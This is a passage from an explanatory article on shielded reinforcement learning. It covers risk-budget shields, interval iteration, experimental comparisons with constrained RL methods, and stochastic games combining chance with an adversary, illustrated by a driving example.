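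The drone beside the building starts with a budget of 0.5. Before take-off, it can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, the reverse, or 0.5 to each, but it cannot assign 1 to both. This avoids the impossibility theorem because the agent has to commit to an assignment before the wind determines where it goes. In the four-step mission, an accident uses a budget of 1, so taking B at the first step requires $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9\, b' \le 0.1$. Then $b' = 0$, and the agent must take A from then on.

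Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that follows these rules stays within the limit. If $\beta$ is exact, the best such policy earns as much reward as the best safe policy. If $\beta$ is nearly exact, the reward is nearly as high, provided some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

The bound must not be too low. The usual way to compute $\beta$ starts from 0 and approaches the true risk from below, so a program that stops early underestimates the risk. The paper therefore uses interval iteration, which calculates a lower and an upper bound and stops when the two are close together.

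They tested the method with limits from 0.001 to 0.05 on a data buffer, four grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man, whose safety model has more than 100,000 states. The shielded agents stayed within the limit during and after training, and in the grid worlds they earned nearly the maximum reward. Agents trained with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two common methods for learning under a constraint, learned to respect the constraint but earned clearly less. The shielded agents learned somewhat more slowly than unshielded ones, and much more slowly in two worlds where the direct route led through lava.

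The limit applies to each episode separately, so with a limit of 0.01, a thousand training episodes can contain about ten accidents on average. The method also requires the true probabilities of everything relevant to safety, whereas a safety game needs only the list of possible outcomes.

### Combining chance with an opponent

Some parts of an environment have reliable frequencies and others do not. An engineer may know how often a road is icy but not how often another driver will swerve. A *stochastic game* contains both kinds of uncertainty. The agent chooses in some states and the opponent in others, and after each choice chance determines the next state. The risk of a state $s$ is

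$$
p(s) = \min_{\sigma} \max_{\tau}\ \Pr\nolimits_s^{\sigma,\tau}(\text{the play reaches an unsafe state}),
$$

where $\sigma$ is a strategy of the agent and $\tau$ one of the opponent. Without chance this is a safety game, and without an opponent it is an MDP.

Suppose another driver may swerve in front of the car once. The car can avoid a collision by braking unless the road is icy, which has a probability of 0.1.

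| Model | Assumption about the driver | Assumption about ice | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety game | worst case | worst case | 1 |
| Stochastic game | worst case | probability 0.1 | 0.1 |
| MDP | swerves with probability 0.05 | probability 0.1 | 0.005 |

If the driver swerves more often than assumed in the MDP, the MDP's risk estimate is too low. The stochastic game gives an upper bound on the risk that holds however the driver behaves, as long as the probability used for ice is right.

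Tempest, the synthesis tool on which TempestPy is built, could already compute shields for MDPs. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* adds algorithms that guarantee correct risk values for stochastic games. Tempest still stores every model state by state, which limits it to small state spaces.

According to the paper, the resulting shield provably enforces the chosen threshold whatever the environment does. This holds for a single action followed by the safest possible play. But the shield compares each action with the threshold separately, so the risks can add up over a run, as in the four-step mission. Only a threshold of 0, which the paper uses in its experiment with a patrolling adversary, also limits the risk of the whole run.
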